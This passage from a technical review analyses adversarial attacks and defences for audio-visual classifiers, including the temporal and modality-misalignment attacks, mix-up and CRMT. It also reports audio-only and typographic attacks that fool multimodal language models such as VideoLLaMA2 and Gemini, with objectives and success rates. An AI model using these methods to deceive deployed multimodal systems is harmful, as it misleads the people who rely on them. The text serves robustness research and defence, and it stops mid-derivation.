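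More elaborate fusion layers did not solve this. Tian and Xu tested sum, concatenation and three more complex layers. In FiLM, the audio features scale and shift the visual ones. In the two gated layers, each modality scales the other by factors between 0 and 1, and the layer then adds or concatenates the results. With all five layers, an FGSM attack on one modality of the MIT-MUSIC clips made the fused model less accurate than a model that used only the unattacked modality.

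Under joint attacks, gated concatenation also outperformed the gated sum, scoring 13.46% against 4.81%. FiLM, which ends in a sum too, scored 3.85%. The modalities scale each other in gated concatenation as well, so the final sum seems to do more harm than the scaling, though the evidence is as thin as before.

### Larger models on AudioSet

AudioSet is a collection of two million ten-second YouTube clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound event. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used it to test where in the network to combine audio and video. They report mean average precision (mAP), which measures how high a model ranks the clips that contain each sound, with 1 as a perfect score. Their attack added the same perturbation, with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.3, to the audio of every test clip and left the video unchanged. They optimised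 this perturbation over the whole training set.

Early fusion, which joins the visual features to the spectrogram, fell from 0.41 to 0.07. Two versions that fuse in the middle of the network fell to 0.19 and 0.21. Late fusion, which combines the predictions of two complete networks, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. An audio-only model fell from 0.39 to 0.10 at the same budget, so the clean video helped every version except early fusion. Late fusion may be more robust because a corrupted audio network can distort only its own prediction, not the visual network's features. But it also has the most parameters, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

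Some sounds were much easier to attack than others. With a perturbation of size 0.1, the audio-only model's average precision fell from 0.77 to 0.61 for speech, but from 0.87 to 0.002 for change ringing (church bells rung in sequence). Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such differences from how each class is arranged in feature space, without running an attack on every clip.

Their density measure looks at the outer shell of a class. Take the average feature list of the class as its centre. Let $R_c$ be the distance from the centre to the farthest of its $n_c$ clips, and $R_{\tau,c}$ the radius that contains a share $\tau$ of them. If $V(R)$ is the volume of a ball of radius $R$, the density is

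$$\rho_c = \frac{(1-\tau)\,n_c}{\log V(R_c) - \log V(R_{\tau,c})}$$

With $d$ features the volume grows as $R^d$, so the denominator equals $d \log(R_c/R_{\tau,c})$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.8 and a class has 1,000 clips, 512 features and an outer radius of 10. If the inner radius is 8, the density is $200/(512 \times 0.223) \approx 1.8$. If the inner radius is 9, the same 200 clips fill a thinner shell and the density is about 3.7. The measure also doubles when the number of clips doubles, so it partly reflects how much data a class has.

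The convexity measure, $\kappa_c$, is the share of 2,000 points, each chosen at random on the line between two points of the same class, that the model still assigns to that class. A low value means the class region has gaps or dents, where other labels lie close to its members.

AudioSet classes with higher convexity lost a smaller share of their performance under attack, and denser classes also tended to be more robust. Sirens, which have simple waveforms, were more robust than traffic noise. These are correlations, and the amount of training data could explain part of the link between density and robustness.

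### Mix-up as a cheaper defence

Li, Qu and colleagues used the two measures to adapt mix-up, a technique that trains a model on blends of examples. For clips $i$ and $j$ from different classes and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the blended clip is

$$\tilde{x}_a = \alpha x_{a,i} + (1-\alpha)x_{a,j}, \quad \tilde{x}_v = \alpha x_{v,i} + (1-\alpha)x_{v,j}, \quad \tilde{y} = \alpha y_i + (1-\alpha)y_j$$

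With $\alpha = 0.7$, blending a dog clip with a violin clip gives a barking dog overlaid with a faint violin in both the audio and the video, labelled 70% "dog barking" and 30% "playing violin". They blended only classes with convexity below 0.5 and density above 8, to fill the dents in class regions that already had dense shells. Mix-up needs no inner maximisation, so it takes far less compute than adversarial training.

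On AudioSet they compared it with a simple form of adversarial training, using twenty-step PGD and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1:

| Model | Attack | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-only | None | 0.383 |
| Audio-only | Sound | 0.183 |
| Fused | None | 0.427 |
| Fused | Sound | 0.310 |
| Fused | Picture | 0.339 |
| Fused | Both | 0.182 |
| Fused, with mix-up | None | 0.424 |
| Fused, with mix-up | Both | 0.234 |
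| Fused, with adversarial training | None | 0.397 |
| Fused, with adversarial training | Both | 0.199 |

The undefended models show the same pattern as the smaller ones. Adding video raises mAP from 0.183 to 0.310 if the attacker changes only the sound, but an attack on both sound and video removes the whole gain.

Under the joint attack, mix-up's mAP is 0.035 higher than adversarial training's, and mix-up keeps more of the clean performance. Adversarial training has a slightly higher area under the ROC curve, at 0.900 against 0.891. However, adversarial training's robust mAP is only 0.017 above the undefended model's, so mix-up was compared with a weak version of adversarial training. On Kinetics-Sounds, mix-up raised accuracy under a joint attack from 5.0% to 15.2%, but Li, Qu and colleagues report no adversarial training results for that dataset.

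Mix-up did much worse than adversarial training in a later comparison. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, tested both methods on Kinetics-Sounds under joint PGD attacks with a total $\ell_2$ size of 0.5. Mix-up scored 32.7% and adversarial training 50.7%. On VGGSound, a set of clips in 309 classes with visible sound sources, the scores were 13.5% and 40.9%. Their mix-up may lack the density and convexity thresholds, but those would have to add 18 points on Kinetics-Sounds and 27 on VGGSound to close the gap.

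### Modality preference

Fused models often rely heavily on one modality. If that modality already gives good answers, little training error remains to make the model learn from the other. Yang and colleagues call this modality preference, and on Kinetics-Sounds their model relied more on the sound. It labelled 64.3% of clean clips correctly, 48.0% without the picture and 23.0% without the sound. A PGD attack of size 1.0 lowered accuracy to 61.6% when applied to the picture and to 11.0% when applied to the sound.

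Other models trained on Kinetics-Sounds rely more on the picture. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues blanked out parts of each modality, their model's accuracy fell by up to 12.3 percentage points more for the picture than for the sound. In 2022 experiments by Li, Qu and colleagues, an attack on the sound lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.6%, while an attack on the picture lowered it to 6.6%.

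The preference therefore can't come from the dataset alone. The encoders probably account for much of it. Tian and Xu's model, which also relied more on the picture, had a visual encoder pre-trained on other data and a small audio network, whereas Yang and colleagues used a ResNet18 for each modality. A defence that protects only the picture because it mattered more in one paper could protect the wrong modality in another model.

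### A bound on the smallest harmful perturbation

Yang and colleagues analyse models that concatenate their features and apply one linear layer. Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ the runner-up. The gap between their scores is $c_a\zeta_a + c_v\zeta_v + \beta$, where

- $\zeta_a$ and $\zeta_v$ are the margins of the sound and the picture, which measure how far each feature list lies on the correct side of the boundary between $y$ and $j$,
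- $c_a$ and $c_v$ are the weights of the two modalities in the fusion, and
- $\beta$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the clip.

A perturbation succeeds once the gap reaches zero. To limit how fast that can happen, they use Lipschitz constants $\tau_a$ and $\tau_v$, the most that each margin can change per unit of perturbation. A sound perturbation of size $\|\delta_a\|_2$ lowers the gap by at most $c_a\tau_a\|\delta_a\|_2$, and likewise for the picture. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any perturbation that changes the label must then satisfy

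$$\|\delta\|_2 \ \ge\ \frac{c_a\zeta_a + c_v\zeta_v + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_a\tau_a)^2 + (c_v\tau_v)^2}}$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the size of the sound and picture changes together. Wide margins raise the bound. A large weight on a modality with a large Lipschitz constant lowers it, and Yang and colleagues call the product $c\tau$ the modality's vulnerability indicator.

Suppose both margins of the dog clip are 1 and $\beta$ is 0. The picture has weight 1 and Lipschitz constant 1. The sound has weight 2 and Lipschitz constant 2, so the more fragile modality has the larger weight. The bound is $(2+1)/\sqrt{4^2+1^2} \approx 0.73$. With the picture alone it would be 1, so adding the sound makes the guarantee worse. But if the weight of the sound drops to 0.25, the bound becomes $1.25/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2} \approx 1.12$, which is better than with either modality alone. In this example, fusion can help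 if the weight of the fragile modality is small enough.

This bound gives the attacker one total budget. With a separate $\ell_2$ budget for each modality, as in most audio-visual attacks, the same argument shows that the clip is safe if

$$c_a(\zeta_a - \tau_a\epsilon_a) + c_v(\zeta_v - \tau_v\epsilon_v) + \beta > 0$$

So the sound adds to the guarantee only if its margin is larger than the amount the attacker can subtract from it. In the example, with both budgets at 0.7, each unit of weight on the sound contributes $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$ and each unit on the picture contributes $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so the picture alone is safe. At the original weight of 2, the sound lowers the total to −0.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. There may still be no successful attack, because the Lipschitz constants describe the worst case and real perturbations may do less.

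### Training against the preference

Certifiable robust multimodal training (CRMT), the method that Yang and colleagues derive from this bound, tries to widen the weaker margin and then rebalance the weights. In an ordinary linear layer the same numbers determine both, so improving one can spoil the other. They therefore replace the layer. Each class gets a unit-length direction in each modality, at right angles to those of the other classes, and a separate weight that sets how much the modality counts for that class. Training then has two steps:

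1. Train the encoders, directions and weights with the cross-entropy plus a penalty on narrow margins.
2. Freeze the encoders and directions, and adjust only the weights to raise the average of the lower bound, rewritten for the new layer.

For one clip, the penalty in the first step is

$$\log\left(\sum_{m \in \{a,v\}} \frac{\sum_{k\neq y} e^{s_k^{(m)}}}{e^{s_y^{(m)}}}\right)$$

where $s_k^{(m)}$ is the score of class $k$ from modality $m$ alone. With only two classes, if the sound favours the correct one by 3 and the picture by 0.5, the two terms are $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The picture accounts for 92% of the sum, so the penalty mostly pushes the model to learn more from the picture.

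CRMT involves no attacks. CRMT-AT combines it with adversarial training. These are accuracies (%) on clean clips and under joint PGD with a total size of 0.5:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Kinetics-Sounds, PGD | VGGSound, clean | VGGSound, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 26.8 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 46.8 | 52.6 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
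| CRMT-AT | 76.2 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 41.4 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT gains 20 percentage points over ordinary training, and 9.5 when added to adversarial training. The corresponding gains are 6.8 and 0.5 points on VGGSound, and 0.2 and 0.4 on UCF101, where the two modalities are colour frames and motion between frames. So CRMT helps a lot on Kinetics-Sounds, but on the other two datasets nearly all of CRMT-AT's robustness comes from adversarial training. Even on Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT-AT does not remove the preference for one modality. Under single-modality PGD attacks of size 1.0, it scores 69.8% when the picture is attacked and 46.4% when the sound is.

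The word "certifiable" refers to the bound, not to the accuracies in the table, which come from running attacks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied the same imbalance in 2025 and found that an attack does more damage if it concentrates on the more vulnerable modality. Their training method, VARMAT, directly reduces the gradient norms of all modalities to balance them. Gradient norms are easier to measure than Lipschitz constants, but they describe the model only near the current input.

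### Newer models built on transformers

Most of the models above use convolutional encoders. Many newer audio-visual models use transformers, whose attention layers can mix information from sound and picture throughout the network. The bound then does not apply directly, because each modality's features depend on both inputs.

Yang and colleagues tested two such models without adversarial training. A transformer pre-trained on images scored 67.9% on clean Kinetics-Sounds clips but only 8.7% under joint PGD, compared with 26.8% for their convolutional model. CRMT raised the transformer's accuracy under attack to 20.8%. For a transformer trained from scratch on VGGSound, they used only the first step of CRMT, and robust accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.0%.

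*Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (2025) tested CAV-MAE, an audio-visual transformer, and several multimodal large language models, which answer questions about a clip in words. The attacks changed only the picture and left the sound clean. PGD lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy from 82.3% to 31.4% on Kinetics50, a set of 50 action classes, and from 65.5% to 36.3% on VGGSound. VideoLLaMA2, one of the language models, lost less than one percentage point on either set, and the paper concludes that multimodal language models are generally robust to adversarial attacks.

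Attacking only the audio can be enough to fool an audio-visual model. In *SoundBreak* (2026), the strongest audio-only attack cut VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, from 95.6% to 3.9%. Only lowering the probability of the correct answer changed about 10% of the answers that had been right. Pushing the audio encoder's features away from their clean values changed 89%, and combining six objectives changed 96%. Whether a model looks robust can therefore depend on both the modality attacked and the attacker's objective.

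However, the perturbations in *SoundBreak* were obvious. In the combined attack, the added noise had roughly four times the power of the original sound. The same perturbation was also much less effective on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, where it changed 13.8% of the correct answers. *SoundBreak* does not test adversarial training or other defences, so it does not show how much of this weakness training could remove.

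## How do attacks use timing and the agreement of sound and picture?

A PGD attack on a clip tries only to raise the classification loss. Zhang and colleagues add two terms to the attacker's objective. One measures how much the features change over the course of the clip, and the other measures how similar the audio features are to the visual ones. Both are meant to improve attack transfer. (Some attacks on timing simply delay the sound relative to the picture, but these two work with small perturbations.)

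### The masking experiments

The idea came from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues masked (blanked out) random parts of clean clips along the time axis. They masked the sound alone, the picture alone, both at the same moments, or both at different moments. Accuracy fell further when the sound and picture were masked at the same moments. If only the sound of a bark is masked, the picture still shows the dog barking, but masking both at once leaves the model with neither cue.

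They then used masking to strengthen FGSM, which had fooled the seven models other than the surrogate in an average of 31.7% of cases. They made several copies of each clip, masked different parts of each copy, and used all the copies to compute the gradient. Masking the sound raised this transfer rate by up to 3.8 percentage points, masking the picture by up to 9.3, and masking both by up to 13.8, to about 45.5%.

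The likely reason is that an ordinary perturbation can exploit a quirk in how the surrogate responds to one moment. Masking removes that moment from some of the copies, so the combined gradient favours changes that work throughout the clip, which are more likely to work on another model too. Masking too much removes information that the attack needs, and transfer gets worse again.

The attack worked about equally well whether or not the masks covered the same moments in sound and picture, with a gap of at most 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues still take this gap as a sign that agreement between sound and picture weakens the effect of a perturbation, and they cite it as part of their case for attacking that agreement.

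### The temporal invariance attack

The temporal invariance attack (TIA) adds a penalty on features that vary over time:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathrm{Var}\Big[\big\{\mathbb{E}\big(f_a(\mathcal{T}_a(x_a+\delta_a);\theta_a)(t)\big)\big\}_{t=1}^{T}\Big] + \mathrm{Var}\Big[\big\{\mathbb{E}\big(f_v(\mathcal{T}_v(x_v+\delta_v);\theta_v)(t)\big)\big\}_{t=1}^{T}\Big]$$

The first half concerns the sound and the second half the picture. For each modality, the calculation goes as follows:

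1. Add the perturbation to the clip and apply a random transformation $\mathcal{T}$, which may scale, mask or blur the input or mix it with another.
2. Run the result through the encoder, which gives a list of features for each time step $t$.
3. Average each list into a single number. (The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ here means the average over features, not over clips.)
4. Compute the variance of these $T$ numbers.

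Suppose the picture of the dog clip has average features of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 at three time steps. Their variance is 0.06. If a perturbation changes them to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, the variance falls to about 0.002. An attacker using TIA wants $\mathcal{L}_R$ to be small, so they would choose the second set of features if both did equal damage to the classification.

The reasoning is similar to that for masking. Some features an encoder extracts from the dog clip last for the whole clip, like the fur and the fence, and others appear for an instant. Zhang and colleagues expect a perturbation aimed at the lasting features to transfer better, because other models probably rely on them too.

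The introduction to their paper instead describes TIA as "introducing inconsistencies across consecutive frames". That fits the formula poorly, since minimising the variance makes the frames more alike, at least by this measure. Their method section matches the formula and describes perturbations that are consistent and coherent across frames.

The variance is also a crude measure of consistency. Suppose an encoder outputs two features, $(1, 0)$ in one frame and $(0, 1)$ in the next. Both features have changed, but their average is 0.5 in each frame, so the variance is zero. The attacker can also lower the variance without making the clip steadier, because halving every feature divides the variance by four.

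It is unclear how much of TIA's strength comes from the variance penalty, because Zhang and colleagues do not report results for TIA with the random transformations but without the penalty. The masking experiments showed that the transformations improve transfer by themselves.

### Attacks that break consistency instead

Other attacks on video instead try to make neighbouring frames look unrelated. The attack in *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) uses a universal perturbation, meaning one perturbation that the attacker can add to any video. It is 32 frames long and repeats if the video is longer. Computing it requires only still images and an image classifier, not a video model.

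Let $F(x)$ be the features that the image network computes for an image $x$, and $\delta^n$ the $n$th frame of the perturbation. The attack minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\eta_k),\, F(x+\delta^n)\big) + \sum_{j \in J} \mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\delta^n),\, F(x+\delta^{n+j})\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The first sum makes the perturbed image look different from the original, to which the attack adds a little random noise $\eta_k$ to avoid overfitting. The second sum takes one image, adds neighbouring frames of the perturbation to it, and makes the results look different from each other. Kim and colleagues used four noise samples and neighbours up to two frames away.

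The perturbation was tested, with a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), on video classifiers that were not used to make it. Against six models trained on Kinetics-400, a set of human action videos, its average success rate was 79.3%, compared with 65.9% for a similar universal attack without the second sum. On UCF-101, another set of action videos, the rates were 52.0% and 30.5%.

These rates probably include videos that the models misclassified even without an attack. On clean videos, the models misclassified an average of 28.6% of Kinetics-400 and 9.6% of UCF-101. Including them would explain much of the difference between the two datasets, but not the difference between the two attacks.

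The attack without the second sum also lacks the random noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In a better test that held the computation constant, using four noise samples and the two nearest frames worked significantly better than using six noise samples and no neighbouring frames. This suggests that breaking consistency helps.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, also use a temporal term that pushes neighbouring frames apart. They attack systems built on publicly available video encoders and test mainly on temporal action detection, which means finding when each action in a long video starts and ends. Mean average precision was about 50% on clean videos. It fell to 11.0% under an attack that only moved the encoder's features away from their clean values, and to 9.9% when the temporal term was added. Adding a contrastive term instead, which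 compares clean and perturbed frames, lowered it to 4.0%, and using all three terms lowered it to 3.3%. The temporal term strengthened the attack, but much less than the contrastive term did.

Making frames more alike and making them less alike can both improve an attack. The two aims are compatible to some extent because the papers measure consistency differently. In the example with features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the variance in TIA's penalty is zero, which is ideal for TIA, and the cosine similarity is also zero, which would suit Kim and colleagues' attack. Whether an attack makes frames more or less alike may also matter less than its other parts. A simple check would be to reverse the sign of TIA's penalty and see whether transfer gets worse, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

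Ordinary perturbations also depend on frame order. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), randomly shuffling the frames of attacked videos removed much of the effect of an iterated FGSM attack with a budget of 4/255, and did little harm to the classification of clean videos. Kim and colleagues' perturbation still works when it starts up to eight frames late, but a delay is an easier test than shuffling because it keeps neighbouring frames together.

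A defender could also look for unnatural jumps between frames. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) suggests this defence against its own attack, which uses time-shifted copies of a video and produces perturbations that are inconsistent from frame to frame. TIA might be harder to catch this way, since it favours steady features.

### The modality misalignment attack

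The modality misalignment attack (MMA) tries to make the audio features and the visual features less similar. Zhang and colleagues describe the measure as cosine similarity. But if $f_a$ and $f_v$ stand for the two feature lists of the perturbed clip, their printed formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_M = \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\|f_a \cdot f_v\|_2}$$

The denominator is wrong. The dot product of two lists is a single number, and the norm of a single number is its absolute value, so the formula divides the dot product by its own size. The result is always 1 or −1 (or undefined, if the dot product is zero). Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so it would give the attacker no direction to follow. The correct denominator is the product of the two separate norms:

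$$\mathcal{L}_M = \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|_2\,\|f_v\|_2}$$

This is presumably what they computed.

A larger problem is that the similarity may not measure whether the sound and picture match. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attack learn to predict labels, and nothing in that training requires the tenth audio feature and the tenth visual feature to stand for the same thing. Some other models are trained to place matching sounds and pictures close together in a shared space, so a barking sound should be near a picture of a dog and far from a picture of a violin.

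Suppose a model with concatenated features has $f_a = (3, 0, 1)$ and $f_v = (3, 1, 0)$ for the dog clip. The cosine similarity is $9/10 = 0.9$. If we swap the first two audio features and the matching weights in the last layer, the model gives the same scores for every clip, but $f_a$ becomes $(0, 3, 1)$ and the similarity falls to 0.3. So for this kind of model, the similarity depends partly on the arbitrary order in which the encoder lists its features.

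The measure makes more sense when the fusion layer adds the features. The two feature lists then share the same weights, so if they are similar, both modalities tend to support the same classes. MMA should therefore work better on models that add the features. Zhang and colleagues did find models with concatenation harder to fool, but this held for attacks in general, not just MMA.

### Is disagreement good for the attacker?

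Zhang and colleagues support MMA by comparing four existing attacks: FGSM, iterated FGSM and two versions with momentum. They find that the attacks that transferred better also left the audio and visual features less similar, and conclude that lower similarity leads to better transfer.

This is weak evidence because it is a correlation over only four attacks. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would line up in this order by chance one time in 24. Another explanation is that a more effective attack distorts the features more, which could both fool other models and reduce the similarity. The results of MMA are better evidence because the attacker lowers the similarity on purpose.

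There is also reason to expect an attack to be weaker when the sound and picture support different wrong classes. Suppose a model adds the evidence from both modalities and gives the dog clip a score of 6.0 for "dog barking" and 2.8 each for "baby crying" and "playing violin". The attacker can use each modality to move one point from "dog barking" to another class. If both points go to "playing violin", its score rises to 4.8 while "dog barking" falls to 4.0, and the attack succeeds. If the sound moves its point to "baby crying" and the picture moves its point to "playing violin", those classes score 3.8 each, and the attack fails because "dog barking" still has the highest score at 4.0.

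*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested attacks that insert misleading words into the input of large multimodal models. On both Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview, the attack was stronger when sound and picture promoted the same wrong answer than when the attacker used only one of them. On the Gemini model, the matching attack succeeded on 9.3% of questions about the picture and 19.9% of questions about the sound.

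The typographic attacks target a particular wrong answer, though, while any wrong answer counts as a success for MMA. MMA could also help with transfer even if it slightly weakens the attack on the surrogate. The nearest wrong class may be violin for one model and baby for another, and a perturbation that pushes the two modalities in different directions depends less on which class is nearest. This is a guess, but it would explain how both sets of results could be right.

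### The combined attack

The combined attack (TMA) uses both terms together with the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$:

$$\max_{\delta_v,\,\delta_a}\ \mathcal{L}_{cls} - \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_R - \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_M \quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_v\|_p \le \epsilon_v,\ \ \|\delta_a\|_p \le \epsilon_a$$

The minus signs mean that the attacker wants a high classification loss, little variation over time and little similarity between the modalities. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two matter.

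Suppose both weights are 1. One perturbation gives the dog clip a classification loss of 2.0, a variance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8, so its total is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Another has a classification loss of 1.8, a variance of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.3, so its total is 1.4. TMA selects the second, which is a weaker attack on the surrogate but is meant to be a stronger one on other models.

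Zhang and colleagues don't state the weights or perturbation budgets they used. The missing budgets matter more, because almost any attack succeeds if the perturbation can be large enough. Their comparisons between attacks are informative if every attack had the same budget, but their success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers.

### How well the attacks work

The eight models in the main experiments combine two visual encoders, two audio encoders and two fusion layers. Zhang and colleagues compared their attacks with five earlier ones. The strongest of these was generally PAM, the path-augmented method, which alters the input in various ways to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. These are the main results:

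| Test set or target | Attack | Made on | Tested on | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | One model | The same model | 78.3 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | One model | Seven others | 31.7 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | TMA | One model | All eight | 95.2 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | TIA, MMA or TMA | Seven models | The eighth | 100 |
| MIT-MUSIC | Best earlier attack | One model | All eight | 85.1 |
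| MIT-MUSIC | MMA | One model | All eight | 93.7 |
| MIT-MUSIC | TIA | One model | All eight | 95.2 |
| MIT-MUSIC | TMA | One model | All eight | 97.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | PAM | Several models | VideoLLaMA2 | 41 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | TMA | Several models | VideoLLaMA2 | 74 |

The rows marked "all eight" mix white-box and transfer results, because one of the eight models is the surrogate. This hardly matters for strong attacks, since even if TMA fooled the surrogate every time, its average over the other seven models would be $(8 \times 95.2 - 100)/7 \approx 94.5\%$. But the mixing can make weak attacks seem to transfer better than they do. FGSM's average over all eight models would be 37.5%, almost six points above its true transfer rate.

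On Kinetics-Sounds, TIA beat PAM by 15.7 points. Zhang and colleagues report a further improvement of 5.2 points. If this is the gain from adding MMA, TIA alone reached about 90% and PAM about 74%. On MIT-MUSIC, combining the attacks gained only 1.9 points over TIA. The test set holds a fifth of the 685 videos, so that gain is fewer than three videos per model. The 12-point lead over the best earlier attack is about 16 videos.

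Attacks made with iterated FGSM transfer less well as the number of steps grows. Momentum delays this decline but doesn't prevent it, and it can even lower the success rate. On one model that combines features by adding them, FGSM succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the version with momentum was 2.3 points lower. Zhang and colleagues say their own terms help the search escape local optima that work only on the surrogate.

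When the attacker uses seven models to attack the eighth, TIA, MMA and TMA all succeed every time. The attacks are therefore strong, but these results can't show which is strongest or whether the combination is better than its parts. Using several surrogates is very effective by itself, since even FGSM reaches an average of 79.9% in this setting against the models with concatenation.

The eight models are also easy targets for a transfer attack because they are built from the same few parts and trained on the same dataset. Three of the seven surrogates have the same type of visual encoder as the target, and three have the same type of audio encoder. One surrogate differs from the target only in its fusion layer. The attacker doesn't know the target's parameters but knows almost everything else. Zhang and colleagues found on MIT-MUSIC that perturbations transferred more easily between similar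 models.

VideoLLaMA2 is a harder target because it is a large multimodal model with different encoders. Zhang and colleagues used a group of their smaller models to make 100 perturbed clips with TMA and 100 with PAM, then asked VideoLLaMA2 to name the main object making the sound. It was wrong on 74 of the TMA clips and 41 of the PAM clips. In one case it mistook an aeroplane for car racing.

A difference of 33 clips is too large to be chance, so TMA seems to transfer better than PAM to a very different model. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the clean clips VideoLLaMA2 gets wrong. If it got 30 wrong, up to 30 of the 74 failures might have happened without any attack.

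### Attacking large models through sound alone

*SoundBreak* also used VideoLLaMA2 as its main target, but its attacker had full access to the model and changed only the sound. The attacker trains one ten-second perturbation, starting from a recording of bells, and adds it to every clip, repeating it in longer ones. Because every clip gets the same perturbation, it can't follow the timing of a particular bark, but the strongest versions still succeeded.

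One of its six objectives resembles MMA but avoids the problem of comparing unrelated feature spaces. It minimises the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean audio features of the same clip. Both feature vectors come from the same encoder, so the tenth feature means the same thing in each, and reordering the encoder's features doesn't change the similarity.

This objective succeeded 89% of the time on AVQA, compared with 10% for the objective that only lowers the probability of the correct answer, but the gap depends heavily on training. The 10% came from 300,000 updates on 2,000 clips. The same objective succeeded 87% of the time with 372,000 updates on 1,000 clips, and 93% of the time with 500,000 updates on 10,000 clips. A low success rate may therefore mean that the attacker stopped too early. The results also varied with the random starting point, so comparisons between objectives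 need several runs.

Another of the six objectives increases the model's attention to the sound, where attention is the weight that a transformer gives to each part of its input. This objective succeeded in 56% of cases, while reducing attention to the picture succeeded in only 19%. When *SoundBreak* combined all six objectives, average attention to the sound rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while attention to the picture fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. The model still attended to the clean picture, but the corrupted sound had much more influence than before.

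The perturbations in *SoundBreak* transfer poorly to other models and other types of sound. The objective that lowers the probability of the correct answer changed 10.3% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers, but only 4.6% of those of Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% of those of Qwen 3 Omni, two other models that process sound, video and text. This was the weak version of the attack, so there was little to transfer, but the stronger encoder attack also changed the features of other audio encoders less than those of the encoder it targeted. A perturbation trained on musical performances changed 89% of the correct answers about music, but only 2.3% of those on AVQA.

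Zhang and colleagues' attack transferred from other models to VideoLLaMA2 much more successfully than *SoundBreak*'s. This could be because their attack, unlike *SoundBreak*'s, perturbs the picture as well as the sound, computes a new perturbation for each clip, and uses several surrogates. The size of the perturbation may matter too. *SoundBreak* allows changes of between 0.3 and 1.0 to a waveform with a maximum value of 1, at least five times the 0.06 that Tian and Xu used.

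## Why do these attacks complicate the min-max objective?

In theory, they don't. TIA, MMA and TMA keep to the usual budgets, so adversarial training with an exact inner maximisation would already protect against them. Let $S$ be the set of permitted pairs $\delta = (\delta_v, \delta_a)$, let $L(\delta)$ be the classification loss on the perturbed clip, and let $\hat\delta$ be the pair that one of these attacks finds. Since $\hat\delta$ is in $S$,

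$$L(\hat\delta) \ \le\ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\delta)$$

If training brings the right-hand side below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the dog clip, the model labels the clip correctly under TIA, MMA and any future attack with the same budgets.

TIA's random masking and blurring don't affect this argument if the attacker uses them only to compute gradients, because the clip that reaches the classifier is still the original plus a small perturbation. If the attacker submitted the blurred clip itself, the perturbation could be outside $S$.

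In practice, training doesn't find the exact maximum, and some ways of disturbing timing or audio-visual agreement fall outside $S$.

### When the search stops short

The inequality compares TMA with the true maximum, but a model trained with PGD learns only from the perturbations that PGD finds. Suppose the worst possible loss on the dog clip is 1.0, PGD reaches 0.5 and TMA reaches 0.9. The clip then counts as safe during training, although TMA may still change its label.

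An extra term can help a search by changing its path. For example, suppose a perturbation is a single number $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss has a low peak at 0.4, a valley at −0.2 and a higher peak at −0.8. A search that takes small uphill steps from a random start ends at the low peak whenever it starts to the right of the valley, which happens 60% of the time. Five independent starts would all miss the higher peak only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$), but adversarial training usually uses one start per clip in each batch. A penalty that pulls the search left strongly enough can carry it across the valley, though the same pull would be harmful if the higher peak were on the right.

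Two results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that common searches fall short on audio-visual models. Iterated FGSM did not always beat one-step FGSM, even with full access to the model. Perturbations made on seven models sometimes fooled an eighth more often than white-box attacks on that model did. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, the white-box search must have missed perturbations that were available to it. However, the models were undefended, and PGD with several random starts might have done better.

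### Training on the combined loss

Zhang and colleagues also propose their own form of adversarial training, which uses TMA's combined loss to choose the perturbations. The aim is to train on stronger attacks, but it can select an example with a lower classification loss. Leave out the variance term and take two candidate perturbations of the dog clip, with a weight of 1 on the similarity:

| Perturbation | Classification loss | Similarity | Combined objective |
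|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The attack picks B, so the model trains on a loss of 1.7 even though the worst case is 2.0. The attack would pick A if the weight were below $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$.

There is a limit to how much classification loss the attack can give up in this way. Let $\delta^*$ maximise the classification loss and $\hat\delta$ maximise the combined objective. Since $\hat\delta$ scores at least as well as $\delta^*$ on the combined objective,

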